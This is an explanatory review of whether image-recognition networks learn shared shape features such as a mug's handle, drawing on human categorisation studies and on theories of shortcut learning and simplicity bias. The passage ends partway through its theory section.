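# Shape features shared by a category, such as a mug's handle: what neural networks learn of them and whether learning them helps generalisation

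## What a common feature is, and how a network learns to recognise objects

Most mugs are open cylinders with a handle on one side. People can name a mug even when its colour, size or material is unfamiliar, and a natural explanation is that they use the features nearly all mugs share. Artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn a task from examples, can also name mugs in photographs, often very accurately. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied for years whether the networks use the same features. This matters in practice because a network that recognises mugs by their glaze may fail on a mug with a new glaze.

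Discussions of the subject tend to run three claims together:

1. People recognise categories by common features, meaning properties that most members of a category share. For everyday objects these are largely features of shape.
2. Networks trained on labelled photographs do not learn the common features, or learn them and do not use them.
3. Networks that partly succeed in learning and using common features generalise better, which is to say they do better on images outside their training.

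None of these follows from the others. People could rely on handles to recognise mugs while networks did well using glaze, and a network could respond to handles without generalising any better.

Researchers also disagree about how to describe what networks learn. According to *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, networks can encode small pieces of contour but are not sensitive to how the pieces fit together. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the widespread view that networks depend mainly on texture. On generalisation, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, expect the most robust systems to combine texture with overall shape. Burgert and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say that a preference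 for texture or shape does not reliably predict how well a network generalises.

### Common features and diagnostic features

A feature can be common in a category without helping anyone identify the category. *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) defines two conditional probabilities that distinguish how common a feature is from how useful it is for identification. Category validity is the probability that an object has the feature, given that it belongs to the category (P(handle given mug)). Cue validity is the probability that an object belongs to the category, given that it has the feature (P(mug given handle)).

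In an invented set of 100 photographs, 40 show mugs and 60 show other vessels, such as bowls, vases and jugs. A handle is visible in 36 of the mug photographs; the other four mugs have no handle or have it turned away from the camera. Of the other vessels, 18 have a handle. The handle's category validity, the share of mug photographs that show a handle, is 36/40 = 0.90. Its cue validity, the share of photographs with a handle that show mugs, is 36/54 = 0.67. Two more invented features show how much these two values can differ.

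| Feature | Mugs with it (of 40) | Other vessels with it (of 60) | Category validity | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible handle | 36 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Open top | 40 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Speckled glaze | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Every mug has an open top, but so does everything else in the set. The open top's cue validity of 0.40 is therefore just the share of mugs among the photographs, and an open top doesn't help to identify them. Only one mug in four has the speckled glaze, but every vessel that has it is a mug. The glaze is diagnostic, meaning that it distinguishes the category from the alternatives in the set. The open top is common but not diagnostic, while the handle is common and fairly diagnostic.

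Cue validity depends on what those alternatives are. If the 60 other vessels were all tumblers without handles, the cue validity of the handle would rise to 1.00, while its category validity would stay at 0.90. A handle is less useful for telling mugs from teapots, which usually have handles too. *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (2018) treats the handle as a feature that can separate a mug from a cup, an otherwise similar object.

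Corter and Gluck point out that neither number alone explains why people prefer some categories to others. Widening a category never lowers cue validity, since an object with a handle is at least as likely to be a vessel as to be a mug. Narrowing it tends to raise category validity, because the members of a narrow category vary less. Their own measure, category utility, is how much learning an object's category improves guesses about its features. Suppose someone guesses "handle" as often as handles occur. Without knowing the category, they guess "handle" and are right in 0.54 × 0.54, or 29%, of cases. If they know the object is a mug, this rises to 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%. Mugs make up 40% of the set, so the gain is 0.40 × (0.81 − 0.29), about 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.02 for the glaze and zero for the open top.

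A common feature need only appear in most members of a category, so a handle counts even though some mugs lack one. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that members of a category may overlap like the strings AB, BC, CD and DE, where each string shares a letter with a neighbour but no letter appears in all of them. They studied attributes that people can list in words, such as having legs, but conceded that separate attributes "may be an analytic myth", since the context of an attribute can change how people perceive it. For example, a handle on the side of a cylinder helps to make it a mug, but the same loop arching over the opening makes it a pail.

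### Texture and the kinds of shape

Texture is a fine, repeated surface pattern, such as the speckle of a glaze or the weave of a knitted mug cover. Shape covers several things that researchers try to separate. Local shape is the edges and contour pieces within a small region of the image, such as a stretch of curved rim or the corner where the handle meets the wall. Global shape is the outline and form of the whole mug. A part is a component that people can pick out and name, such as the handle. Part arrangement is where the parts lie relative to one another, and papers often call sensitivity to it "configural".

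Authors draw the boundaries between these differently. Burgert and colleagues count the shape of parts as local, which would include the whole handle, whereas *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* uses "local" for edge segments and the relations between them. The difference affects what a result means for the mug. A network might respond to any C-shaped loop, wherever it appeared, which would be a response to a piece of a mug rather than to "a cylinder with a handle on its side". *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) gives the example of a rabbit, whose ears may be enough to identify it but are often not distinctive enough alone.

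Global shape is also more abstract than a list of contour pieces. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, give the example of a square made of small green dots. It is a square because of how the dots are arranged, and other marks with the same spatial relations would also form a square. A mug drawn in dots likewise keeps its global shape but loses nearly all the local edges of a photographed mug.

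### How a network learns the label "mug"

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three colour values for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Layers of simple units combine these numbers and pass the results to further units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight, and a network may have millions of weights. The network then produces one score for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest score, as Duke University's *Back-Propagation and Networks for Recognition* sets out.

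The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* divides training into two tasks. The first is to define a loss, a number that measures how bad the scores are on the training data, and the second is to find weights that make the loss small. In the usual version, a formula called softmax first converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For a category with score z, it divides e to the power z by the sum of the same quantity over all categories. If a photograph labelled "mug" gets scores of 2 for mug, 1 for bowl and 0 for vase, softmax gives the mug 0.67, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that, 0.41. If a change in the weights raises the mug's score to 3, its share becomes 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction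 that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs.

The standard collection has long been ImageNet, which holds over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, including "coffee mug", "cup" and "teapot". *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) dates the rise of such networks to 2012, when a network named AlexNet trained on 1.2 million of these images and then sorted 50,000 new ones. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 16.4% of the new images, compared with 25.8% for the best system of the year before. Later networks brought that figure below 1%.

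The loss depends only on the scores and the label, so a share of 0.84 for "mug" gives the same loss whether the handle or the glaze produced it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of learning picks any feature that is enough to tell the labels apart on the given data, without taking into account what a realistic example looks like. In the invented set, the rule "call it a mug if it has a handle" correctly labels 78 photographs, 36 of mugs and 42 of other vessels. That is far better than chance, but it leaves 22 errors that other cues could correct.

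Most of the research concerns three types of network:

- **Convolutional networks** apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood of pixels, and later layers do the same with the results of earlier ones, so deeper units draw on larger areas of the image.
- **Vision transformers** cut the picture into patches and use an operation called attention, through which each patch can draw information from all the others, near or far. One model that Doshi and colleagues examine divides a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches.
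- **Vision-language models** train on images together with text. Some learn to match pictures with captions. Others take a picture and a written question and reply in words; *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses questions about which of several panels repeats a given outline under a different texture. A caption can contain the word "handle", so these models may receive information about parts that a bare category label does not supply.

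### Two kinds of generalisation

Generalisation is performance on images the network did not train on. Researchers usually measure it by splitting a collection at random, training on one portion and testing on the rest. Both portions then contain the same mix of mugs, backgrounds and lighting, so the test is called in-distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses images that differ systematically from the training images, such as pencil drawings of mugs, mugs on a beach, or blurred or noisy photographs.

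An in-distribution test cannot show which cue a network uses if several cues work equally well. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on position and a rule based on shape will both succeed on new pictures with the same layout, but only the shape rule will still work if the objects are moved. Position is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. The moons are also smaller than the stars, so a rule that counts white pixels would work too. Varying the size of the objects would make that rule fail, but the position rule would still work. Each out-of-distribution test exposes only the shortcuts that it breaks, so a network that classifies noisy images correctly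 may still fail on drawings.

The argument that common features should help generalisation rests on their category validity. Most mugs have handles, whether they appear in drawings or on beaches, even if their texture and background change. Cue validity also depends on the other objects in the set. If the 60 other vessels in the invented set were all jugs with handles, the handle's cue validity would drop to 36/96, or 0.375. Mugs make up a slightly larger share of the set, 0.40, so a handle would then be weak evidence against "mug", even though the mugs had not changed.

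### Features that are absent, unused or used

A network can fail to benefit from handles because it has no usable record of them, or because it has one that doesn't affect its answer. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that may be true of a system's internal state: it carries information about something, the information is relevant to the task, the information is in a format that later stages can use, and later stages do use it. The paper's example of relevant information in an unusable format is the signal leaving the retina, which contains enough information to identify an object but requires much more processing first.

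The same holds for a photograph of a mug, since a visible handle is in the pixels. Calling the handle "absent" from a network therefore means, in practice, only that a simple readout of the network's internal activity cannot recover whether a handle is there. This readout is usually a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines the accessibility of a feature relative to a stated class of decoders. A more complex decoder might detect a handle that a linear probe misses.

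A network uses information about a mug's handle if changing that information changes its score for "mug". If a probe can recover the information but the score would be the same without it, the feature is present but unused. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against inferring use from a successful probe. They recommend removing or altering the information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

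Even the evidence for presence can mislead, because handles and mugs often appear together. A network might identify all 40 mugs in the invented set by some other cue and hold no further information about handles. A probe could then answer "handle" for every mug and "no handle" for everything else and be right for 78 of the 100 photographs, compared with 54 for answering "handle" every time. A fairer test would use only mugs and compare those with a visible handle to those without.

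Testing whether a network uses a mug's handle is difficult because painting the handle out of a photograph also changes the mug's outline. A lower score might therefore reflect either the missing part or the changed overall shape. Intervening on units inside the network avoids this problem, but Hu and colleagues caution that such an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

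## Studies of people: how parts and shape guide naming

### What a handle does to a name

In 1973 the linguist William Labov published experiments on where cups end and mugs or bowls begin. People named line drawings of vessels that varied gradually in width relative to depth and had one handle, two or none. As the drawings got wider, people gradually switched from "cup" to "bowl". They switched at a smaller width when asked to imagine mashed potatoes inside, and were more likely to say "vase" when asked to imagine flowers.

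Labov condensed the results into a mathematical definition of "cup", as Brett Laybutt calls it in an essay quoted by Improbable Research's *Is it a Mug or Cup?* (2017). A round vessel is a cup if the ratio of its depth to its width differs from 1 by no more than a certain limit. Several features each raise that limit, including a single handle, an opaque glassy material such as china, and use for hot liquids. The further the ratio goes beyond the limit, the less often people use the name.

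Suppose, using invented values, that one handle adds 0.2 to the limit and use for hot drinks adds another 0.2. The results for three vessels, all 6 cm deep and used for coffee, would be as follows.

| Width | Depth divided by width | Distance from 1 | With a handle (limit 0.4) | Without a handle (limit 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 0.86 | 0.14 | cup | cup |
| 9 cm | 0.67 | 0.33 | cup | outside the limit |
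| 15 cm | 0.40 | 0.60 | outside the limit | outside the limit |

People call a narrow vessel a cup even without a handle, and don't call a very wide one a cup even with a handle, so a handle is neither necessary nor sufficient. It affects the name only for vessels of borderline width, where it makes people more likely to say "cup".

The cue validity of a handle for mugs is the share of things with handles that are mugs. It describes a collection of objects and doesn't measure whether people pay attention to handles. Labov varied the drawings he asked people to name, so a change in the names they gave is evidence that they used the property he had changed.

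### Parts in people's descriptions

When people list what they know about an object, most of what they list is parts. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, reanalysed lists that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues had collected by giving people 90 seconds to write down the attributes of a category. Rosch's team kept the attributes that at least a third of them mentioned, and seven judges then corrected the lists. Tversky and Hemenway found that parts made up 20% of the attributes for general categories such as furniture, 64% for everyday ones such as chair, and 60% for narrower ones such as kitchen chair. These figures are slightly high because they count some materials as parts, such as the wood of a guitar.

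Parts also distinguish everyday categories from one another. In lists of attributes for 20 kinds of vehicle, the typical part belonged to three of the 20, while the typical attribute of any other sort belonged to six. For clothing, the figures were three and five. Such parts are common in their category and fairly diagnostic of it.

Tversky and Hemenway suggest that parts matter so much because they link how a thing looks to what it is for. A handle is long, thin and about the right size for a hand, and people use it for grasping. A labelled photograph directly shows only how the handle looks.

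The lists are weaker evidence about vision, because people leave out much of what they know. People listed fewer parts for "desk lamp" than for "lamp", although a desk lamp has all the parts of a lamp. Tversky and Hemenway attribute this to people mentioning what distinguishes a thing from its likely alternatives, which for a desk lamp are other lamps. A person might therefore list "handle" for a mug because it sets mugs apart from their alternatives, yet recognise mugs at a glance by something else.

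### Biederman's theory: from edges to a cup

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that parts do guide recognition at a glance. The theory covers the first moment in which someone recognises an isolated object they weren't expecting. It has five steps:

1. The visual system finds edges, where brightness, colour or texture changes. The result resembles a line drawing.
2. It picks out properties of those edges that would rarely arise by an accident of viewing angle, such as being straight, curved, parallel or symmetrical, or meeting at a point. A curved rod can look straight from one exact position, but a straight line in an image nearly always comes from a straight edge.
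3. At the same time it divides the drawing at deep concavities, the places where the outline turns sharply inward. On a mug these lie where the handle meets the wall.
4. It matches each piece to one of 36 simple volumes, such as a cylinder, block, wedge or cone. Biederman calls these volumes geons. The properties from step 2 are enough to distinguish them: a brick, for example, shows three parallel edges and a cylinder only two.
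5. It compares the volumes and their arrangement with descriptions in memory. The match can be partial, so a chair with a missing leg is still a chair.

The arrangement of parts matters because different objects can have parts of the same shape. A system that detected only a cylinder and an arc would confuse a cup, whose handle joins at the side, with a pail, whose handle joins at the top.

Biederman calculated how many objects such descriptions could distinguish. There are 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs of volumes. The first volume can be larger than the second, smaller or about equal (3 options). It can also be above, below or beside the second, a distinction that Biederman estimated applies to 80% of objects (3 × 0.8 = 2.4). Three further choices about the join have two options each. Each pair therefore has 3 × 2.4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 57.6 possible relations, which gives about 74,600 two-part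 objects. A third volume raises the total to 154 million, while Biederman estimated that a person knows at most 30,000 types of object. If real objects are spread evenly over the possibilities, two or three parts should be enough to identify most of them.

Vessels don't fit that assumption well, because many consist of a cylinder or cone with an arc attached. Biederman notes that moving or changing one part hardly ever turns an object into a different familiar one, so the cup and the pail are an unusual pair.

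### What happens when parts of the drawing are missing

Biederman and colleagues showed 48 people line drawings of 36 common objects for a tenth of a second each. Some drawings left out most of the object's parts. For objects that needed six or nine parts to look complete, three or four parts were enough for people to name them with almost 90% accuracy.

A stricter test removed pieces of contour instead of whole parts. Each of 35 objects had two damaged versions. In one, the gaps fell in the middle of lines, where a viewer can fill them in. In the other, the gaps fell at the concavities, placed so that the remaining lines seemed to continue from one part into the next. For example, the curve of a cup's handle lined up with the curve of its back rim, and the boundary between handle and cylinder disappeared.

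The median error rate for the second version was 100%. Even people who had seen the intact pictures beforehand and then had five seconds to look failed more than 60% of the time. When people saw the version with gaps in mid-line for a tenth of a second, they made errors 65% of the time, but they named it accurately when they had longer to look.

The gaps at the concavities had also destroyed corners, and the missing corners might have caused the failures instead. In a follow-up with 18 objects, the experimenters removed contour either at corners or in the middle of lines, without creating false continuations. When 65% of the contour was missing and people had a tenth of a second to look, error rates were 54% for missing corners and 31% for missing mid-lines. Both rates fell below 10% when people had three quarters of a second. Losing corners therefore slowed people down, but the objects in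 the earlier experiment were unrecognisable because their parts had been falsely joined.

These experiments are good evidence that people need to be able to separate an object into parts, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Biederman acknowledges that none of them tested the particular set of 36 volumes, or whether there is any fixed set. They also did not rule out that people match the edges and corners in the image directly, without building volumes from them.

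### Objections to the part-based account

A stone and a loaf of bread are each a single rounded lump without distinct parts, so a description in simple volumes hardly distinguishes them. Biederman limits his theory to objects with definite boundaries and supposes that people recognise water, sand and snow mainly by texture and colour. Even some bounded objects, such as hairbrushes and keyboards, seem to need a description of texture as well as volumes.

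Biederman's theory has difficulty with objects that differ mainly in proportion. A cup, a mug and a wide bowl with a handle may all be a cylinder with an arc at the side. The theory allows only coarse comparisons of size, because Biederman considered fine judgements of length too slow and unreliable for recognition at a glance. Yet Labov's drawings changed from cups to bowls through small changes in proportion. The theory could explain how someone immediately recognises a drinking vessel, but choosing between "cup" and "bowl" requires further information.

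Researchers also disagree about how much recognition depends on viewpoint. Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman found in 1992 that people who had learned unfamiliar bent-wire shapes from certain angles made more errors as the view moved away from those angles. This suggests that people store particular views of an object, since a description of the object's volumes should hold from most directions. Biederman and Bar (1999) distinguish properties that stay the same when an object rotates, such as whether an edge is curved, from those that change, such as how strongly it curves. Wire shapes differ mostly in the second kind of property, so they may be an unfavourable test of the idea that people store volumes. A mug's handle stays curved as the mug turns, but when the mug's body hides the handle, only a cylinder is visible.

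People also use colour and texture. They can find a particular shirt in a pile of laundry from a scrap of visible fabric, which Biederman explains as inference from a short list of candidates. When Biederman compared line drawings with colour photographs, people named the photographs 11 milliseconds faster on average but made slightly more errors. Colour gave no extra help with objects that have a typical colour, such as bananas, but that group also included forks and cameras, whose colour is much less useful for identifying them. Biederman expects colour and texture to help more when edges are hard to see, as they often are in ordinary photographs.

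### How children extend a new name

Children's use of shape is clearest when they learn a name for something they have never seen. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones established this in an experiment, published in 1988, with two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults. According to van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, the experimenter showed a small U-shaped wooden object and called it a "dax". Each of the other objects differed from it in one respect; some were larger, some had a cloth or sponge surface, and some had another shape. The experimenter asked whether each one was a dax, or held up two and asked which was the dax.

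Children and adults reliably extended a new name from one object to others of the same shape, even when size or texture differed. When asked which objects went together, without being given a name, they relied on shape less, though still more than on size or texture. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias. Research on networks uses the same term for a different measurement, as *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) points out. The network test uses images that combine the shape of one familiar category with the texture of another, so it involves no new names.

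The dax experiment tested global shape, not parts. According to *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning*, the matching object in the standard task has exactly the same simple shape as the named object, and the other objects share no parts with the named one. A child can therefore succeed without dividing the objects into parts or noticing how the parts are arranged. Recognising a new mug is harder, because its handle and body differ somewhat from those of every mug the child has seen.

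Augustine, Smith and Jones (2011) review evidence closer to Biederman's theory, from experiments in which children saw familiar objects either as detailed models or as a few plain geometric volumes in the right arrangement. The youngest recognised only the detailed versions. Within about six months of development, children recognised the plain ones just as well, and this ability correlated with the number of object names they knew. The correlation doesn't show which comes first, since learning names might direct attention to shape, or seeing shape better might make names easier to learn.

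According to *Beyond the Shape of Things*, adults name objects by both shape and function but give priority to function. The paper's explanation for why infants start with shape is that they can see it at once, whereas they learn what an object does only by watching or handling it. Naming a mug by its shape usually gives the same name as naming it by its function.

Van der Zee and colleagues repeated the dax experiment with Gable, a border collie that reliably knew the names of 43 toys. After ten minutes with a new object, Gable chose the object of the same size in all ten trials that offered a larger alternative, but showed no preference for the same shape. After 39 days with the object, the dog tended to choose by texture. Gable was only one dog, and it handled the objects with its mouth, where size and texture are easy to feel, but the result suggests that learning many names for objects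 isn't enough by itself to produce a preference for shape.

### Monkeys, people and networks on the same tasks

Monkeys are a closer comparison because their vision is much like human vision but they have no language. If monkeys categorise as people do and networks do not, the difference is between animals and machines. If monkeys instead categorise like networks trained only on images, language and culture may explain part of the difference between people and those networks.

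Several rules can fit the same training pictures, as with the stars and moons. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore tested three rhesus monkeys on new images after each round of training. The monkeys dragged a picture on a touchscreen to one of two boxes and got juice for correct choices. They learned to separate living from non-living things with about 90% accuracy in four to six days, then went on to other rules, such as separating mammals from reptiles and amphibians.

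In three of the tasks, the monkeys trained on 100 pictures and then saw well over a thousand new ones. They got 75–93% of the new pictures right, and did about as well on kinds of object absent from training. When Zhang and colleagues assigned kinds of object to the boxes at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly, so they hadn't simply memorised pictures in the main tasks.

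Some of the new pictures lacked an obvious cue. In the task with living things, the monkeys were right on 73–88% of cartoons, silhouettes and close-ups of animals without visible legs. They separated mammals from other animals 70–80% of the time when the fur texture was distorted, but failed on scrambled-looking images that kept texture and fragments of form without a recognisable object. Their results on silhouettes show that they could use global shape when little else was available. None of the tasks required them to notice a single part or its position, as telling a cup from a pail does.

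People learned the same rules within 20 to 30 trials and then made almost no errors. Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each image by combining accuracy with response time. Images that were harder for people tended to be harder for monkeys too, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.43 across tasks. On the three large tasks, linear probes of the networks' internal activity scored above 90%, compared with about 60% for similar classifiers trained on basic measurements of colour or texture. The networks therefore contained the information needed for these tasks, though they may not use it to assign their ordinary labels.

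The differences were larger for rules that depend on knowledge. The monkeys got 46–64% right when separating objects related to fire from objects related to water, and networks trained only on images got 53–75%. When separating objects from Western and Eastern culture, the monkeys were at chance and the networks got 46–60%. People were almost perfect on both tasks. Across all tasks, the monkeys' pattern of successes and errors was closest to that of the image-only networks, while people's was closest to that of networks trained on images with text.

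On rules like these, people differ from learners that have only images, whether animal or machine. The same difference may not hold for shared shape features, because mooncakes and Easter eggs don't share a visible feature with the rest of their groups the way mugs share a handle. The results also don't isolate the effect of language. CLIP, one of the networks trained with text, was above chance on both of the knowledge-based rules, but it had also learned from hundreds of millions of pictures, far more than ImageNet contains.

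## Theory: why training on labels can leave the handle unlearned

A network trained on labels can lower its loss just as well by using glaze as by using handles, provided the glaze separates mugs from the other objects. Once the network gives the correct label a high score on almost every training photograph, its loss is near zero and learning another cue can hardly reduce it. If the network reached that point by using glaze, further training does little to strengthen its response to handles.

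### Two cues that always agree

We can show this by hand with a logistic model, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results to get a score s. A positive score means "mug". Let the label y be +1 for a mug and −1 for any other vessel, and suppose the texture cue is 3y and the handle cue is y. Both cues always match the label in sign, but the texture cue is three times as large, perhaps because glaze covers more of the picture.

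The loss for one image is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its cue times 1/(1 + e^(ys)), a factor that is 0.5 when the score is zero and approaches zero as the score for the right answer grows. This factor is the same for both cues, so weights that start at zero always stay in the ratio 3:1. If the weights are 3c and c, a mug scores 9c + c = 10c, and texture supplies 90% of that. A mug with the texture of another vessel scores −9c + c = −8c, so the model labels it according to its texture. Longer training increases c without changing the ratio.

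One training step of size 1 brings the texture weight to 1.5, the handle weight to 0.5 and the score to 5. The factor falls from 0.5 to 0.0067, so the next step is about 75 times smaller. A stronger texture cue leaves the handle with a smaller weight. If training stops when every image scores 5, the handle's weight is 0.5 when the texture cue is three times as large as the handle cue, but only 0.14 when it is six times as large.

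*Gradient Starvation* (2020) builds a general theory of this effect. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that when two features differ in strength and their learning is linked, the stronger starves the weaker. The proof covers tasks with two categories and very wide networks, whose output stays almost linear in their weights during training. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), in which features that appear in most images of a category slow the learning of those that appear in fewer. Both versions put the handle at a disadvantage, because it is small and the mug's body hides it in some views.

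The main test in *Gradient Starvation* was to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the digits shown in two colours. Colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. After ordinary training, a network got 23.7% of the test images right, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey digits. Adding a penalty on large scores, which the paper's theory predicts will let features develop more independently, raised test accuracy to 68.4%. This network still responded to colour when the digit was missing, so it had apparently learned shape in addition to colour.

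In that test, however, colour was a better guide to the training labels than shape, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong and shape could predict at most 75% of them. The test therefore doesn't show a network ignoring a better cue. The researchers also used the test conditions to tune the penalty. Starvation can also be useful if new images resemble the training images, because ignoring weak cues keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

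### When texture is sometimes wrong

Real glazes are imperfect predictors. Suppose that texture agrees with the label in only 90% of images, while the handle always does. In the first step, the average update to the texture weight is proportional to 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4, and the update to the handle weight to 1. The early weights are therefore 2.4c for texture and c for the handle. An image with the wrong texture scores −7.2c + c = −6.2c for its correct label, so the model misclassifies it.

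After one step of size 1, the ordinary images already have high scores and contribute little to the gradient, so the exceptions begin to correct the model. They are a tenth of the images but account for 87% of the gradient on the handle weight, and they also push the texture weight down.

| Training steps | Texture weight | Handle weight | Texture's share of an ordinary image's score | Exception's score for its correct label |
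|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 88% | −3.1 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.53 | 48% | +0.1 |
| about 60 | 0.38 | 3.4 | 25% | +2.3 |
| about 33,000 | 0.37 | 9.9 | 10% | +8.8 |

The handle's weight keeps growing while the texture's weight levels off, so the direction of the two weights approaches (0, 1), which uses only the handle. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves the general result for logistic models without a penalty on large weights. If some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly, the weights converge in direction to the rule with the maximum margin, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between categories. Here that rule gives texture no weight, because any texture weight would bring the exceptions closer to the boundary.

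Convergence is extremely slow, as the last two rows show. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly increasing the magnitude of the weight vector while slowly changing its direction. Stopping early or penalising large weights leaves some reliance on texture.

A similar correction may occur in real networks. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a network has fitted the images that a shortcut classifies correctly, the exceptions' relative influence on training can grow enough to overcome the preference for the shortcut, at least in capable models. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a related effect on coloured digits. With large training steps, individual units relied increasingly on colour until a large update reset them, presumably after errors on exceptions.

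### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can also fit the exceptions by attaching the right label to details unique to each photograph, such as a particular scratch or pattern of noise. It can do this without changing its texture rule.

The two-cue model can do the same if each image has a private cue. Such a cue could plausibly have a strength of 10, because thousands of tiny differences between images can add up to a strong signal. If every private cue is that strong and 10 of 100 training images are exceptions, the maximum-margin rule gives texture a weight of 0.17 and the handle 0.30, on a scale where every training image scores 1. For a training exception, texture contributes −0.51, the handle +0.30 and the private cue +1.21. A new exception has none of the memorised details, so it scores −0.21 and the model labels it by texture. Training accuracy is already 100%, and further training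 will not change the outcome.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly the same set-up. Its shortcut was right in 90% of training examples and scaled up by a factor of five. Without noise features specific to each example, the model first learned the shortcut and then switched to the reliable cue. When these features were present, it memorised the examples where the shortcut failed and kept using the shortcut. The paper also proves that a linear model will follow the shortcut on almost every new example if there are enough noise features and the shortcut is strong enough to be learned first.

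In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that making a model much larger than it needs to be to fit its training data can increase errors on exceptions to a spurious correlation, even as average accuracy improves. They attribute this to a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible. If a texture rule is right for 90% of mugs, a model that uses it has to memorise only the other 10%. Exceptions are therefore most likely to correct the rule when they are numerous or hard to memorise, and a handful of oddly glazed mugs are neither.

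### What makes a cue easy to learn

The two-cue model assumes that texture has the larger signal. To explain why a network would learn texture before handles, we need to know what makes a cue easy to learn.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature as simpler the fewer straight cuts it needs to separate the categories, with one cut being the simplest case. Suppose a measurement ran from −1 for a handle on the left, through 0 for no handle, to +1 for a handle on the right. Mugs would lie at both ends and other vessels in the middle, so separating them would take two cuts, whereas a measurement of glaze might need only one.

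Their theorem covers these two kinds of feature in a network with one hidden layer, a single layer of units between input and output. Each unit passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero (a ReLU unit). Both features predict the label perfectly, and many other inputs are pure noise. After training, the network relies almost entirely on the one-cut feature. Its weights for the two-cut feature hardly change from their random starting values, even if that feature separates the categories by a wider margin.

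To test deeper networks, Shah and colleagues joined two small pictures into one. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks learned to classify these images perfectly. Replacing the bottom halves with random ones didn't change their answers, but when the top halves were replaced instead, their accuracy fell to chance. Yet one of the networks could learn to tell the vehicles apart, reaching 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

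In another experiment with artificial data, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. Networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Networks trained without it learned the complex features and scored 100%. The preference for the simple feature therefore reduced accuracy even on data of the same kind as the training data.

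*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias more rigorously than earlier work and shows that networks with one hidden layer have it. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the proof to data whose classes no single straight cut can separate. It also suggests that training to a very small loss may strengthen the bias, the opposite of what happens in the two-cue model when memorising is impossible.

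The training method matters too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that on one artificial task, plain gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, learns a curved one closer to the best possible. But in the main example of *Gradient Starvation*, switching to Adam made no difference. The test with digits and vehicles is also open to dispute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) treats a network's strongest components as its most important features, and with this method it finds networks that do respond to the vehicles.

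*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A feature is more available if its signal is larger or repeated more often, and less available if recovering it takes more layers of computation.

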